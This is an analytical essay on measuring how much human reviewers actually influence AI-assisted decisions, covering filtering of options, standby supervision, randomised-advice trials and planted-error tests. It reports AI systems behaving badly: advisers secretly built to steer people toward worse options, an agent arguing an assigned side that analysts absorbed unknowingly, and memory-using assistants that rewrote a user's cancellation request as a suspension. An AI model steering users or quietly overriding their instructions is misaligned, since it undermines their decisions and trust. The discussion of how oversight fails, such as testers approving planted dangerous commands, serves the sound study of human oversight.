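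They therefore compared the FTC's cases with the preferences of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw it. They measured those preferences by the ratings that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group, gave to senators. These ratings alone predicted 82 percent of individual senators' votes on FTC issues. Between 1964 and 1976, when the subcommittee was more liberal, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth in Lending Act, a newer consumer law, and a smaller share under older laws such as the Robinson-Patman Act, which protects small businesses.

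Nearly the whole subcommittee changed after the 1976 election, and its average rating fell from 57 to 26 between 1977 and 1979. The FTC still had many cases in progress that suited the old members. Hearings and sanctions followed in 1979. In this account, the agency's overseers had influenced it for a decade with little visible conflict, and they intervened openly when its behaviour no longer matched their wishes. A burst of overrides after a new reviewer arrives may have a similar explanation.

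The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Moe criticised this line of research for showing that Congress could control an agency without showing that it does, and for neglecting other institutions that influence agencies. The FTC and its overseers may also have agreed for reasons unrelated to anticipation. The chairman who took office in 1977 had been chief of staff of the Senate committee and had written much of the legislation the agency enforced.

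An organisation with an AI system can do better by keeping the old version and running it again. Suppose the bank gives June's complaints to the January version and 28 of 100 drafts promise a date, while none from the current version do. The change in the system then accounts for the difference of 28 drafts. To find out whether the compliance officer brought about that change, the bank would check the design history. The evidence would be fairly strong if the developers' notes from the time cited her rejections, the lawyers had issued no instruction, and another branch with the same software and a less demanding reviewer still promised dates. An explanation the developers gave a year later would be weaker evidence, since they may want to flatter her or justify the change.

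### Control of the options

A reviewer can override often and still have little effect on the whole process. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs. An AI system ranks them and recommends the top 20 for interview, and a manager rejects ten of them. Her override rate is 50 percent, but she never sees the other 980 applications and changes the result for only 1 percent of the applicants.

*Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* discusses a definition of power as the ability to restrict outcomes, which fits this case well. The ranking cuts the field from 1,000 applicants to 20, and the manager cuts it from 20 to ten. If someone in the personnel department chose the cut-off and the ranking criteria, they may have more influence than the manager over who gets a job, without ever looking at an application.

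Neither the auto-accept baseline nor the unaided baseline, as researchers would normally measure it, reveals this. Both take the shortlist as given.

The same happens in scientific work. Zheng and colleagues describe Co-Scientist, a system in which specialised AI agents generate and rank hypotheses while scientists set the objectives and give feedback. A scientist who reads only the top of the list has the final say over what to test but may never see the hypothesis she would have preferred. Zheng and colleagues note that whoever chooses which hypotheses or evidence to present can shape a decision without having the right to approve it.

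Options can also narrow before a system ranks them. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* points to the choice of what a system measures, which replaces a person's need with a predicted cost, or merit with a score. An officer who sees only the predicted cost of a claimant's care can disagree with the figure, but she may have no information about needs that cost little to meet.

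Some cases never enter the system. Bachrach and Baratz cite a study of a small town, Springdale, where school administrators had serious grievances but kept quiet because they knew how the town's leaders would respond. Recruiters might likewise stop forwarding applicants without degrees once they expect the system to rank those applicants last. Even a complete list of rejected applications would then omit them. Bachrach and Baratz call this nondecision-making. They accept that nobody can observe a nondecision itself, but argue that a researcher can observe the grievance and the values or procedures that keep it from becoming an issue.

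*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticises the concept for confusing covert control with a more general bias in how a community works. The same distinction applies to a cut-off of 20, which may be somebody's deliberate choice or a default that nobody thought about. The manager's options are equally narrow either way, but another person has taken the decision from her only if the cut-off was chosen deliberately.

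The most direct evidence comes from showing the reviewer what the filter removed. Suppose the company gives the manager a random 50 of the 980 excluded applications, without saying where they came from, and she prefers five of them to at least one of the ten people she chose. That suggests the excluded group contains about 98 such applicants. It shows that the ranking kept out many people she would have wanted, although it cannot have changed the result for all 98, because there were only ten interview places.

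The company can also use the history of threshold changes to check who controls the filter. If the cut-off moved from 50 to 20 in March, the company can count the applicants who fell between the two settings and find out who asked for the change, but only if it logs choices made before a case reaches the reviewer. If the manager asked for it because she was overworked, the narrow shortlist is partly her own doing. To test the effect of ranking separately, the company could keep the same 20 applicants and shuffle their order.

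### Standby control

An online shop lets an AI agent pay refunds without asking anyone. A supervisor watches a dashboard and can pause the payments, but she hasn't done so in six months. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person in this position may still be in control, provided she would step in if things went off course. A cowboy can control a herd while leaving the cattle alone, as long as they are going the right way and he would turn them back if they strayed.

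Baum and Laux distinguish between a person who acts as a gate, because each decision needs their approval, and one who acts as a switch, because they can only step in. They call the first role constitutive and the second, which this supervisor has, corrective. An older, influential scale of automation puts a computer that acts only after approval at level 5 and one that allows a limited time for a veto at level 6, which makes the second seem only slightly more automated. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between these two levels.

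A corrective supervisor might pause a refund before it goes out, review last week's refunds and have the agent adjusted, or set a maximum refund before the agent starts work. Only the pause changes a particular refund, while the other interventions change how the agent handles later cases. Baum and Laux expect that setting limits in advance, which they call anticipatory involvement, will remain workable when agents act too fast for anybody to watch. The supervisor sets these limits herself, whereas in an anticipated reaction the developers set them because they expect her to object.

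Baum and Laux count a monitor who examines a refund and deliberately lets it through as constitutive if the refund needs her endorsement, however routine her approval has become. If it doesn't, she has certified the refund but had no influence on it, measured against what would have happened under a passive supervisor. She still has a capacity that would make a difference in other circumstances.

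Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, explain a distinction by Brian Barry that helps to measure this capacity. Luck, in Barry's sense, is the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness is how much that probability rises if you try. Suppose the agent handles 97 percent of refunds as the supervisor would wish, and she could raise this to 98 percent by intervening. Her luck is 97 percent and her decisiveness is 1 percentage point. If a faulty update reduced the 97 percent to 60 and she could bring it back up to 95, her decisiveness would be 35 percentage points. Barry held that people have more power the more opposition they can overcome, so we can learn very little about the supervisor's power from six quiet months with a good system.

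Pettit's argument for standby control requires that the supervisor would step in if a problem occurred, but it is easy to mistakenly test whether she would step in if she noticed one. Suppose a fraudster gets the agent to send hundreds of small refunds to the same bank account. The supervisor would pause the payments at once if she knew, but her dashboard shows only the daily total, which has barely moved, so she would never notice. She therefore has no standby control over this kind of fraud, regardless of her job description, though she may still have it over a sudden jump in the daily total.

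An operator's chance of stopping a fault is the product of three probabilities: that she notices it, that she then decides to act, and that her action works in time. If these are 50, 80 and 90 percent, she stops 36 percent of such faults. If she never notices the faults, better training in when to press the pause button won't help.

Under Baum and Laux's definitions, she still seems to count as corrective, because that requires only that some possible intervention of hers would change the result. She does not qualify as a human overseer, at least for this fraud, because an overseer must be systematically prepared and in a position to monitor the system and intervene. They also describe a subtler way to miss a trigger. A clinician who has worked with an intensive-care warning system for a long time may come to judge danger by the same signs the system uses. The clinician can overrule the system,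 but may have trouble recognising a dangerous pattern that it was never built to detect.

Even a supervisor without standby control may have influence through anticipated reactions. If the developers wrongly believe that she checks every account number, they may build in a limit on repeat payments to avoid trouble with her, but her influence lasts only as long as they believe this. A supervisor who would catch every fraud, on the other hand, may have no effect on the design if the developers have never heard of her.

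To test standby control, an organisation has to create the trigger, or a safe imitation of it, without telling the supervisor when it will come. An announced drill can show that the pause button works and that she knows how to use it, but not whether she would notice a problem without warning. The test also has to cover the particular faults she is supposed to stop, since a supervisor who catches a jump in the daily total may still miss fraud spread over many small payments. Between tests, the organisation can check whether the information that would reveal each fault appears on her screen, and whether she opens suspicious accounts that turn out to be harmless. Those investigations lead to no override, but they are some evidence that she is watching.

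## Experiments that vary what the AI recommends

A researcher can test whether a reviewer defers to an AI system by changing the recommendation and seeing whether the decision changes with it. Suppose the benefits agency writes 200 invented claims, each of which an officer could reasonably grant or refuse. A coin flip for each claim determines whether the system recommends granting or refusing it, and the system gives the best honest reasons for that recommendation. The officer doesn't know about the coin. If she grants most of the claims the system recommends granting and refuses most of those it recommends refusing, her own reading of the files did not settle those claims, because the coin flips had nothing to do with what was in the files.

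In an ordinary decision log, the AI's recommendation depends on the case file, so the officer and the system may agree simply because the same bank statement influenced both.

The effect of the recommendation is the difference between two refusal rates. If the officer refuses 80 percent of the claims when the system recommends refusal and 20 percent when it recommends a grant, the effect is 60 percentage points. Assuming she never goes against a recommendation because the system made it, she would refuse 20 percent of the claims and grant another 20 percent whatever the system recommended. The randomly assigned recommendation determines her decision on the other 60 percent.

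Her agreement rate is 80 percent, which is higher than 60 because half of the claims she decides for herself match the coin by luck. With a fair coin,

agreement rate = (1 + effect)/2,

so an officer who ignores the system completely still agrees with it half the time. If she does sometimes defy the system, more than 60 percent of her decisions depend on the recommendation, because defiance and compliance cancel out in the difference.

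The design does not need a correct answer for each claim or a record of the officer's own judgment before she sees the advice. Most older measures need at least one of these.

### Weight of advice and switch rate

Psychologists who study advice usually ask people for a judgment, show them the advice, and ask again. When the judgment is a number, the standard measure is the weight of advice,

(final judgment − first judgment) / (advice − first judgment).

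For example, an analyst estimates that a training programme raises farm output by 2 percent, sees an AI estimate of 6 percent, and settles on 5 percent. Her weight of advice is (5 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 0.75. A score of 0 would mean she kept her own figure, and 1 would mean she adopted the AI's. The measure is undefined when the AI's estimate equals her first estimate.

When people choose between two options, researchers usually measure the switch rate, which is the number of times someone moves to the recommended option divided by the number of times they disagreed with it at first. Someone who initially disagrees with 20 recommendations and then accepts 12 of them has a switch rate of 60 percent. The switch rate estimates the same probability as Guo and colleagues' reliance measure. But people also change their minds just from looking at a case again, so researchers should check how often they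 abandon their first choice when the advice agrees with it.

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence* (2026), argue that agreement and switch rates are not enough to evaluate an AI system. Two hypothetical radiologists each end up agreeing with the system on 85 of 100 scans. The first agreed with it on 80 scans before seeing its output and switched to its answer on 5 of the other 20, a switch rate of 25 percent. The second agreed on 50 at first and switched on 35 of the other 50, a rate of 70 percent. The system changed 5 percent of the first radiologist's decisions and 35 percent of the second's.

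The switch rate distinguishes these two radiologists but doesn't show whether either was right to switch. Some of Campagner and colleagues' formulas therefore separate the disagreements in which the system was correct from those in which the radiologist was. Suppose the system was right in 12 of the first radiologist's 20 disagreements, and all five of her switches were among those 12. She then accepted good advice 42 percent of the time and resisted bad advice every time. She switched too rarely, but a supervisor who saw only her 85 percent agreement might worry that she switched too often.

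Campagner and colleagues applied their measures to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Agreement between clinicians and AI reached 81 percent, but the effect on decision quality varied considerably between fields and was largest for X-rays. Clinicians who read MRI scans tended to stick with their first judgment, which reduced how much the system could help them.

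Campagner and colleagues' definition of "AI influence" also covers changes in how confident someone feels, even if the decision stays the same. This could matter because a doctor who becomes more certain of a diagnosis may not order another test. The term describes the system's effect on the clinician, not a reviewer's effect on a decision. The researchers want to help designers, and they assume that a system with no effect on its users is a waste of money. An organisation that employs a reviewer as a safeguard worries instead that if the system affects her strongly, few decisions may depend on her.

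### Varying how good the system is

Earlier experiments varied the system's ability instead of its position. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer ran two laboratory experiments in which participants did a classification task with help from systems of differing ability. They compared three values of the person's responsibility: the one their entropy formula predicts for a perfectly rational user, the one they calculated from participants' actual behavior, and the participants' own ratings of their contribution.

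The prediction rests on signal detection theory, which describes how someone should decide from ambiguous evidence. Suppose a technician has to judge whether a machine is faulty, and 20 percent of machines are. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, she should call a machine faulty only when her evidence is at least

(1 − 0.2)/0.2 = 4

times as likely to come from a faulty machine as from a sound one. Now give her an alarm. If 60 percent of the machines that set it off are faulty, her threshold after an alarm should fall to 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. If only 5 percent of the others are faulty, her threshold when the alarm stays silent should rise to 0.95/0.05, or 19. A better alarm pushes the two thresholds further apart, so her own evidence changes the decision less often and her predicted responsibility falls.

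Douer and Meyer found that participants' own ratings, like their behaviour, correlated strongly with the formula's predictions. The exception was participants who were poor at the task and had a much better system to help them. They relied on the system too little, so they took on more responsibility than the formula predicts, and their larger share was a sign of worse decisions.

This experiment can show whether people adjust to the quality of a system. Because following a good system is usually right, it is less suited to showing whether they would have followed the same system if it had recommended something else. Researchers can test that by randomising what the system recommends.

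### Fifty analysts and an agent with a random lean

In October 2026, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin reported a trial of this kind with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what an intervention causes. Anthropic's summary of the trial, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), describes the assumption behind it, which is that when experts hand work to an AI agent, the agent writes the code and does the calculations while the expert decides what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence.

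Each analyst worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The client was a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members, and the analyst had to recommend either extending the service to all farms or ending it. The cooperative's board had set a threshold of about a 3 to 4 percent rise in productivity, according to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The analyst's report had to include an estimate, a confidence interval and a recommendation.

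On the way, the analysts had to make four choices that the data could not settle. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost;
- whether to compare farms by adjusting for their differences in level, or by comparing changes over time in the two groups (a method known as difference-in-differences);
- whether the estimate should cover the full membership or only the farms that enrolled;
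- whether to weight farms by how much they produce or count each farm equally.

A coin flip determined which option the agent favoured on each choice, and another determined whether it favoured extending or ending the service. The analysts did not know this. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it, according to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) on the German site KIberblick.

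The analysts held the final say on everything. On the four analytical choices they went with the agent's lean 86 percent of the time, against the 50 percent that chance would produce. Herdağdelen and colleagues had registered four effects to estimate:

| Outcome | Effect of the agent's lean | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Which option the analyst chose on the four analytical decisions | 72 points | below 0.001 |
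| Which policy the analyst recommended | 17 points | 0.069 |
| Whether the recommendation contradicted the analyst's own estimate | 23 points | 0.110 |
| Whether the analyst abandoned a side already taken | 53 points | below 0.001 |

(A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the lean had no effect.)

The first effect and the 86 percent express the same finding, since (1 + 0.72)/2 = 0.86. If no analyst went against the agent's recommendation just to defy it, the coin flip determined the analyst's choice in 72 percent of these decisions. In the other 28 percent, the analyst would have made the same choice whichever option the agent recommended.

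The share of the 72 percent that was deference is less certain, because nobody observed what these analysts would have chosen alone. If they would have formed a view on every one of those decisions, the coin would have matched that view half the time, and only 36 percent of all decisions would count as deference. If they would never have formed a view, for instance because they would not have noticed there was a choice to make, all 72 percent would count. This assumes that analysts whom the recommendation could not sway would have chosen the same option alone. KIberblick gives some reason to doubt the low figure. In 77 percent of decisions the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one, and in 39 percent the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Still, analysts without the agent would have had to pick some measure of yield, and many might have thought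 about the choice then.

Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60 percent of the time when the agent disagreed, so taking a position first did not protect them much. The 53-point effect implies that they switched only about 7 percent of the time when the agent agreed, so few of the switches would have happened anyway. The effect is smaller than the 72 points for all decisions, but analysts chose when to commit and may have done so when they felt most certain. To learn whether committing first helps, a trial would have to randomly assign some analysts to write down their view first.

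The agent's lean had a much weaker effect on the final recommendation, and by the usual 5 percent standard this effect could be chance. Each analyst made four analytical choices but only one recommendation, so the trial had less data for estimating the effect on recommendations. The effect may also have been weaker because analysts already had an estimate to compare with the board's 4 percent threshold when they made their recommendation, and an estimate well above that threshold largely settles the decision.

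That estimate depended on the four earlier choices, however. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues used only the agent's assigned leans to predict which policy each analyst would recommend. They were right 82 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation. So the coin flips appear to have affected the recommendation mostly through the earlier choices. If an organisation had examined only the last step, the analysts would have seemed fairly independent of the agent.

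### How far the result can be trusted

Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after 17 of the 50 analysts had started, which weakens the safeguard against adjusting the questions to fit the data. The delay probably does not matter for the main result. Even if those 17 had followed the agent every time, the other 33 would have had to follow it about 79 percent of the time to produce the overall figure. The exploratory 82 percent figure deserves more caution because no registered plan covered it.

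The sample is a bigger limitation. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and slightly less than a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. Someone who had worked for the cooperative for ten years would probably have had firmer views about yield per hectare. The trial used one task and synthetic data, and the decisions affected no real farms. IT之家 reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect, but with only 50 people, the trial could have missed moderate differences, such as those between junior and senior analysts.

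The agent also argued for one side, as instructed, and rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option. An agent that set out both sides might have had a smaller effect. Herdağdelen and colleagues propose such agents as a remedy, along with ones that ask for the user's view first. Agents that are not told to take a side are not neutral either. With no assigned lean, the agent chose the same set of five options in 91 percent of runs.

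### What the analysts reported

Afterwards the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately. When asked to justify them, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. Fifty-two percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Nobody guessed that the agent's position had come from outside, and the analysts who followed the agent's lean every time were as confident in their recommendations as the others.

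The evidence that the analysts deceived themselves is mixed. They were asked to justify their choices, which calls for reasons about farms and data, so an analyst who found the agent's argument convincing had no obvious reason to mention where it came from. The question about ownership also concerned the recommendation, on which the agent's direct effect was fairly small. An analyst who thought "I compared the estimate with the threshold and decided" may have described that step correctly but overlooked how the estimate came about. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or merely went along.

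Either way, the result is a practical problem for some organisations, which ask reviewers for written reasons as proof that they thought about a case. In this trial, the written reasons sounded like the analysts' own judgment even when a coin toss had determined which side they defended.

People already underestimated such effects before AI agents existed. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the listing price swayed their valuations as much as it swayed those of undergraduates. The students admitted this, while the estate agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgment.

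People's satisfaction with an AI adviser is also a poor guide to whether it steered them well. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about invented financial and emotional problems. Some advisers were secretly designed to steer people towards a deliberately worse option. In the financial scenarios, these advisers shifted preferences towards the worse options by up to 38 percentage points. Yet 87 percent of participants called one version helpful and 79 percent the other, compared with 98 percent for a neutral adviser. A few participants suspected an ulterior motive without being prompted. The choices were hypothetical, so the experiment shows more about how people judge advice than about what they would buy.

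Douer and Meyer's participants, by contrast, had a fairly accurate sense of their contribution. They classified items with help from a system that gave its own classification, so they could see when their answer differed from the system's. The analysts talked with an agent that raised the choices, gave arguments about them and wrote the code, which may make it harder to remember whose idea something was. But the two studies' questions also differed, and no experiment has compared the two settings directly.

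### Following a defensible option

Every choice in the analyst trial was between two defensible options, so no analyst made a mistake by following the agent. Research on overreliance normally counts how often people accept a wrong recommendation or reject a right one, which this trial can't measure. An analyst with an hour to spend might reasonably let the agent pick the method and use the time to check the code. The superior in Aghion and Tirole's model behaves similarly when she approves a proposal that is good enough.

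The analysts also seem to have benefited from using the agent. IT之家 reports that 55 percent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 percent of those done with the agent, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. However, the coin flips determined which way the agent leaned, not who had access to it, so the people in the two groups may have differed in other ways.

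A smaller study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), found less favourable results. Twenty professionals took a data-science hiring test with the same AI agent while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often gave up some progress to break the task down and check the agent's work. The participants chose how much to delegate, so part of the difference may come from weaker analysts delegating more. The two studies' results are compatible, because an agent could reduce errors on average and still leave its least careful users with invalid work.

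Neither result shows which option the cooperative should have wanted. Weighting farms by production gives large farms more influence over whether the service continues, while counting each farm equally protects small ones. Yield per hectare favours output, and yield per unit of cost favours efficiency. Better code would not settle which of these to use. The cooperative has little reason to complain about the trial if it hired an analyst only to make sure the analysis was sound. But if it also wanted her to judge what mattered to its members, that choice was mostly made at random.

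In ordinary use the agent's position would not be random, so it could sway many analysts in the same direction. Suppose 20 cooperatives each hire an analyst, and all 20 analysts use the same agent with the same default preferences. Their reports would mostly rest on the same choices and appear to confirm one another. Herdağdelen and colleagues warn of such false consensus, including in AI safety research. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people stay close to the first suggestion they hear, so a human colleague who spoke first might sway an analyst just as much, but that colleague would not be advising all 20.

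### When the AI alters a decision the person has already made

In the experiments described so far, the person decides after hearing from the AI. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) studied the opposite order, in which a person decides something and asks an AI assistant to carry it out. It examined how assistants that remember earlier conversations use them to second-guess a new instruction. Of the six models tested, some resisted openly, while others did the task but changed the document.

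A later experiment gave 360 participants the same history with the assistant and the same instruction, to cancel. In one condition, the assistant wrote a letter that asked for a suspension instead. Of the 60 people in that condition, 52 sent a letter. Forty-five of them sent the assistant's suspension letter, and only seven sent one that carried out the original decision to cancel.

People therefore finished the task 87 percent of the time and did what they had set out to do 12 percent of the time. Yang calls the second "faithful enactment". A log that recorded only whether the user approved and sent the draft would show 52 successes.

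Of the 45, 11 still wanted to cancel when Yang asked about their final intention, so their letter contradicted what they wanted. The other 34 no longer gave cancellation as their intention, but not all of them were necessarily tricked. Some may have read the letter and decided that a suspension was better, and others may have adjusted their answer to match what they had just sent. The experimenter supplied both the history and the decision to cancel, which probably also mattered. A person trying to leave a gym that had charged them for a year might read the letter more carefully.

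When the assistant resisted openly, by contrast, fewer people finished the task, but the letters they did send followed the instruction. This suggests that an assistant that argues with its user may interfere less with the user's decision than one that appears to cooperate, even though it looks worse in a count of completed tasks. The result also matters for reviewers who decide first and leave the drafting to an AI system. For example, a benefits officer may decide to grant a claim in full and then sign an AI-drafted letter that grants it for only six months.

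### Inferring the person's effect

Because all these experiments vary the AI and observe the person, researchers have to infer the person's effect on the outcome.

The analyst trial allows a partial inference. The analysts overrode the option the agent leaned toward on 14 percent of the analytical choices. This override rate doesn't show whether the overrides improved the analysis, because each choice had two defensible options and no correct answer. It also leaves out anything else the analysts did, such as finding a bug or asking for a plot that changed how the agent proceeded.

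To measure the analysts' effect more directly, a researcher could have the agent write the full report alone, using the same data and the same random leans. If 6 percent of those reports also had serious flaws, and their recommendations matched the analysts', it would be hard to say what the analysts had added. If 30 percent had serious flaws, the analysts would have prevented most of those flaws while still following nearly every lean. Comparing analysts with and without the agent cannot distinguish these possibilities, because both groups include an analyst.

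A reviewer may also be valuable for rejecting bad recommendations, which an experiment that randomizes only among defensible options can't measure. Suppose two analysts accept all four of the agent's randomized recommendations, but only one would refuse a proposal to drop every farm where the service had failed. They would get identical scores, and a researcher could tell them apart only by having the agent recommend something wrong.

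## Tests with planted errors

An organisation can find out whether a reviewer would stop a wrong recommendation by putting planted errors, which are recommendations made wrong on purpose, in her queue. Suppose the benefits agency picks 20 claims that plainly deserve payment and makes the system recommend refusing them. The officer sees them among her ordinary cases and doesn't know which they are. Her catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that she stops or corrects, so if she grants nine of the 20 claims, it is 45 percent.

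Because the agency chose the claims, it knows the right decision for each one and avoids the problem of selective labels. It also knows that all 20 refusals would have gone out under auto-accept. The officer's nine grants therefore measure her influence on these claims compared with auto-accept, and each grant is an improvement. The agency can't get this measure from her ordinary log, because three overrides in a month could mean she corrected three out of three mistakes or three out of 30.

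The test can distinguish between reviewers whose logs look the same. An officer who grants 3 percent of claims at random without opening a file would probably catch one planted error or none, while a careful reader should catch many more. But the test does not count anything a reviewer did earlier to improve the system, and it does not measure how often the system is wrong in ordinary use. An officer who catches 80 percent of errors prevents 40 mistakes a year if the system makes 50, but only four if it makes five.

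### Sensitivity and criterion

An officer could catch every planted error by sending back every recommendation. The agency therefore also needs her false-alarm rate, the share of correct recommendations she objects to.

Signal detection theory, which Douer and Meyer used to predict how people respond to an alarm, combines the two rates. It assumes that each file leaves the officer with some level of suspicion. In the model, suspicion follows one bell curve for right recommendations and another of the same width for wrong ones. The curves overlap, but wrong recommendations look more suspicious on average. The officer's sensitivity is how well she can tell wrong recommendations from right ones. Her criterion is how suspicious a file must look before she objects.

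An article on baggage screening, AIRPORT's *Reliable Measurements of Threat Detection* (2003), gives the usual formula for sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The hit rate is the catch rate. The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 2 percent becomes about −2. The result, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two bell curves. One simple measure of the criterion is −z(false-alarm rate), which is how far a file must stand out from the average correct recommendation before the officer objects.

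Suppose an officer reviews 1,000 recommendations in January, 100 of them wrong, and overrides 68. In June she reviews a similar thousand and overrides 98. The table gives two ways this could have happened.

| | Wrong recommendations stopped, of 100 | Correct recommendations stopped, of 900 | Override rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 50 | 18 | 6.8% | 2.1 | 2.1 |
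| June, if she tells them apart better | 80 | 18 | 9.8% | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| June, if she objects more readily | 62 | 36 | 9.8% | 2.1 | 1.8 |

Training might make her better at telling wrong recommendations from correct ones, while a supervisor's complaint about rubber-stamping might make her readier to object to both. The override rate is the same in either case, and the catch rate rises in both, though by different amounts. After the complaint, she stops 12 more wrong recommendations but also 18 more correct ones. An agency that measured only the catch rate might wrongly conclude that the complaint had made her a better judge of claims. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how bad it is to accept a wrong recommendation compared with stopping a correct one.

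### One dangerous command per tester

Developers who use Claude Code with manual permissions approve or reject commands before the agent runs them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well this works. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

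Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, stopped the command. The rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

With so many testers, chance would shift the overall figure by only about two percentage points in either direction. But each person saw only one planted error, so the figure can't show how individuals differ. Perhaps one tester in seven reads every prompt and the rest read none, or perhaps everyone reads about one prompt in seven. The first would be a reason to choose reviewers carefully, and the second a reason to show them fewer prompts.

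Each tester saw only one planted command, so the 17 and 5 percent figures come from different people. The fall is consistent with people approving more automatically as prompts pile up, but testers who reached their fiftieth prompt before the dangerous command appeared may have been working faster from the start. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the command appeared.

Anthropic also does not report how often the testers rejected harmless commands, so nobody can calculate their sensitivity (d′). If they rejected 3 percent of them, the rate at which users reject permission prompts in ordinary use, d′ would be about 0.8, well below the benefits officer's 2.1. If they rejected harmless commands at the same 13.6 percent rate as dangerous ones, d′ would be zero, and the 143 catches would not be evidence that anyone had recognised the danger.

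The setting could have raised or lowered the result. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no code of their own to lose, so anyone who thought it was disposable might reasonably have approved a command that would wreck it. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to welcome a low figure, because it published the result while announcing that an automated check would replace most of these prompts by default. It did not publish the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was.

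These are good reasons to distrust the exact catch rate. But even if the true rate were three times as high, the approval prompt would be a weak safeguard, because most of the dangerous commands would still get through.

### A heart-sound aid that got worse

The trial with 50 analysts left open whether people resist advice better if they commit to a view first. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this by randomly assigning when people saw the AI's recommendation.

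The 48 participants, 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students, listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. Half saw the AI's recommendation before they listened. The other half listened and classified the sound themselves, then saw the recommendation and could revise their answer.

The researchers told everyone that the system was 96 percent accurate, but they had edited its recommendations by hand so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as a further sign that something had gone wrong.

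Participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so 58 percent is also the catch rate. The group that judged first caught 52 percent of the errors and the group that saw the recommendation first caught 65 percent, the opposite of what Schlicker and colleagues had predicted. With 24 people in each group, the gap has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so it is only weak evidence that judging first does harm, though the trial gives no sign that it helps.

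The first answers of the group that judged first also served as an unaided baseline. They were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, so tiredness and the mismatched pictures are unlikely to explain the decline. But in each of the last three blocks the group's final answers were less accurate than their first ones, so some participants had the right answer and gave it up. The group also became less confident in their first answers as the trial went on, although those answers had not got worse. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the participants doubted themselves when they should have doubted the system, perhaps because they believed the 96 percent figure.

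In the first block, the participants were less accurate than the system, which was right nine times in ten. They overrode too many good recommendations when the system worked and accepted too many bad ones when it failed. Encouraging them to object more readily would have made them more accurate in the last block but less accurate in the first. They needed to notice that the system had changed, and few of them did. Afterwards, six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that it had become less reliable, and 18 did so when the researchers asked about changes.

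A reviewer who rejects bad recommendations one at a time may never report that the system is broken. Planted errors scattered among the cases can't test for this, because they barely change the system's overall quality. A tester has to make the system worse for a while, as Schlicker and colleagues did. Accuracy in their study fell unusually steeply, and they can't separate the effect of that fall from the effect of the mismatched pictures in the last block. The participants also had no patient to examine and no other clinical information. A real fault might be subtler, but a physician might also have other ways to notice it.

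### Wrong grades from a colleague or an AI

A reviewer may see a mistake and still not correct it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) used grading errors that were easy to see. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw one student exercise with five answers, each marked as correct or incorrect, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. For some teachers, four answers were correct and the fair grade was 8, so the suggested grade was too harsh. For others, one answer was correct and the fair grade was 2, so it was too lenient. The suggested grade was randomly attributed to either a colleague or an AI system, and the teachers then gave their own grade.

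The suggested grade was always three points off. The average distance between the teachers' grade and the fair one was:

| Suggested grade | From a colleague | From an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Too lenient | 1.9 | 1.8 |

When the grade was too harsh, the AI label increased the distance by 0.3 points, or 22 percent, after adjustment for differences between teachers. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference, so the effect was not a general tendency to defer to machines.

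The share of teachers who caught the error can't be calculated from these average distances. An average of 1.5 could mean that half the teachers restored the fair grade and half left the 5 untouched, or that every teacher moved the grade halfway. If a test counted any change as a catch, teachers who all moved halfway would get a perfect score, though every student would still have the wrong grade.

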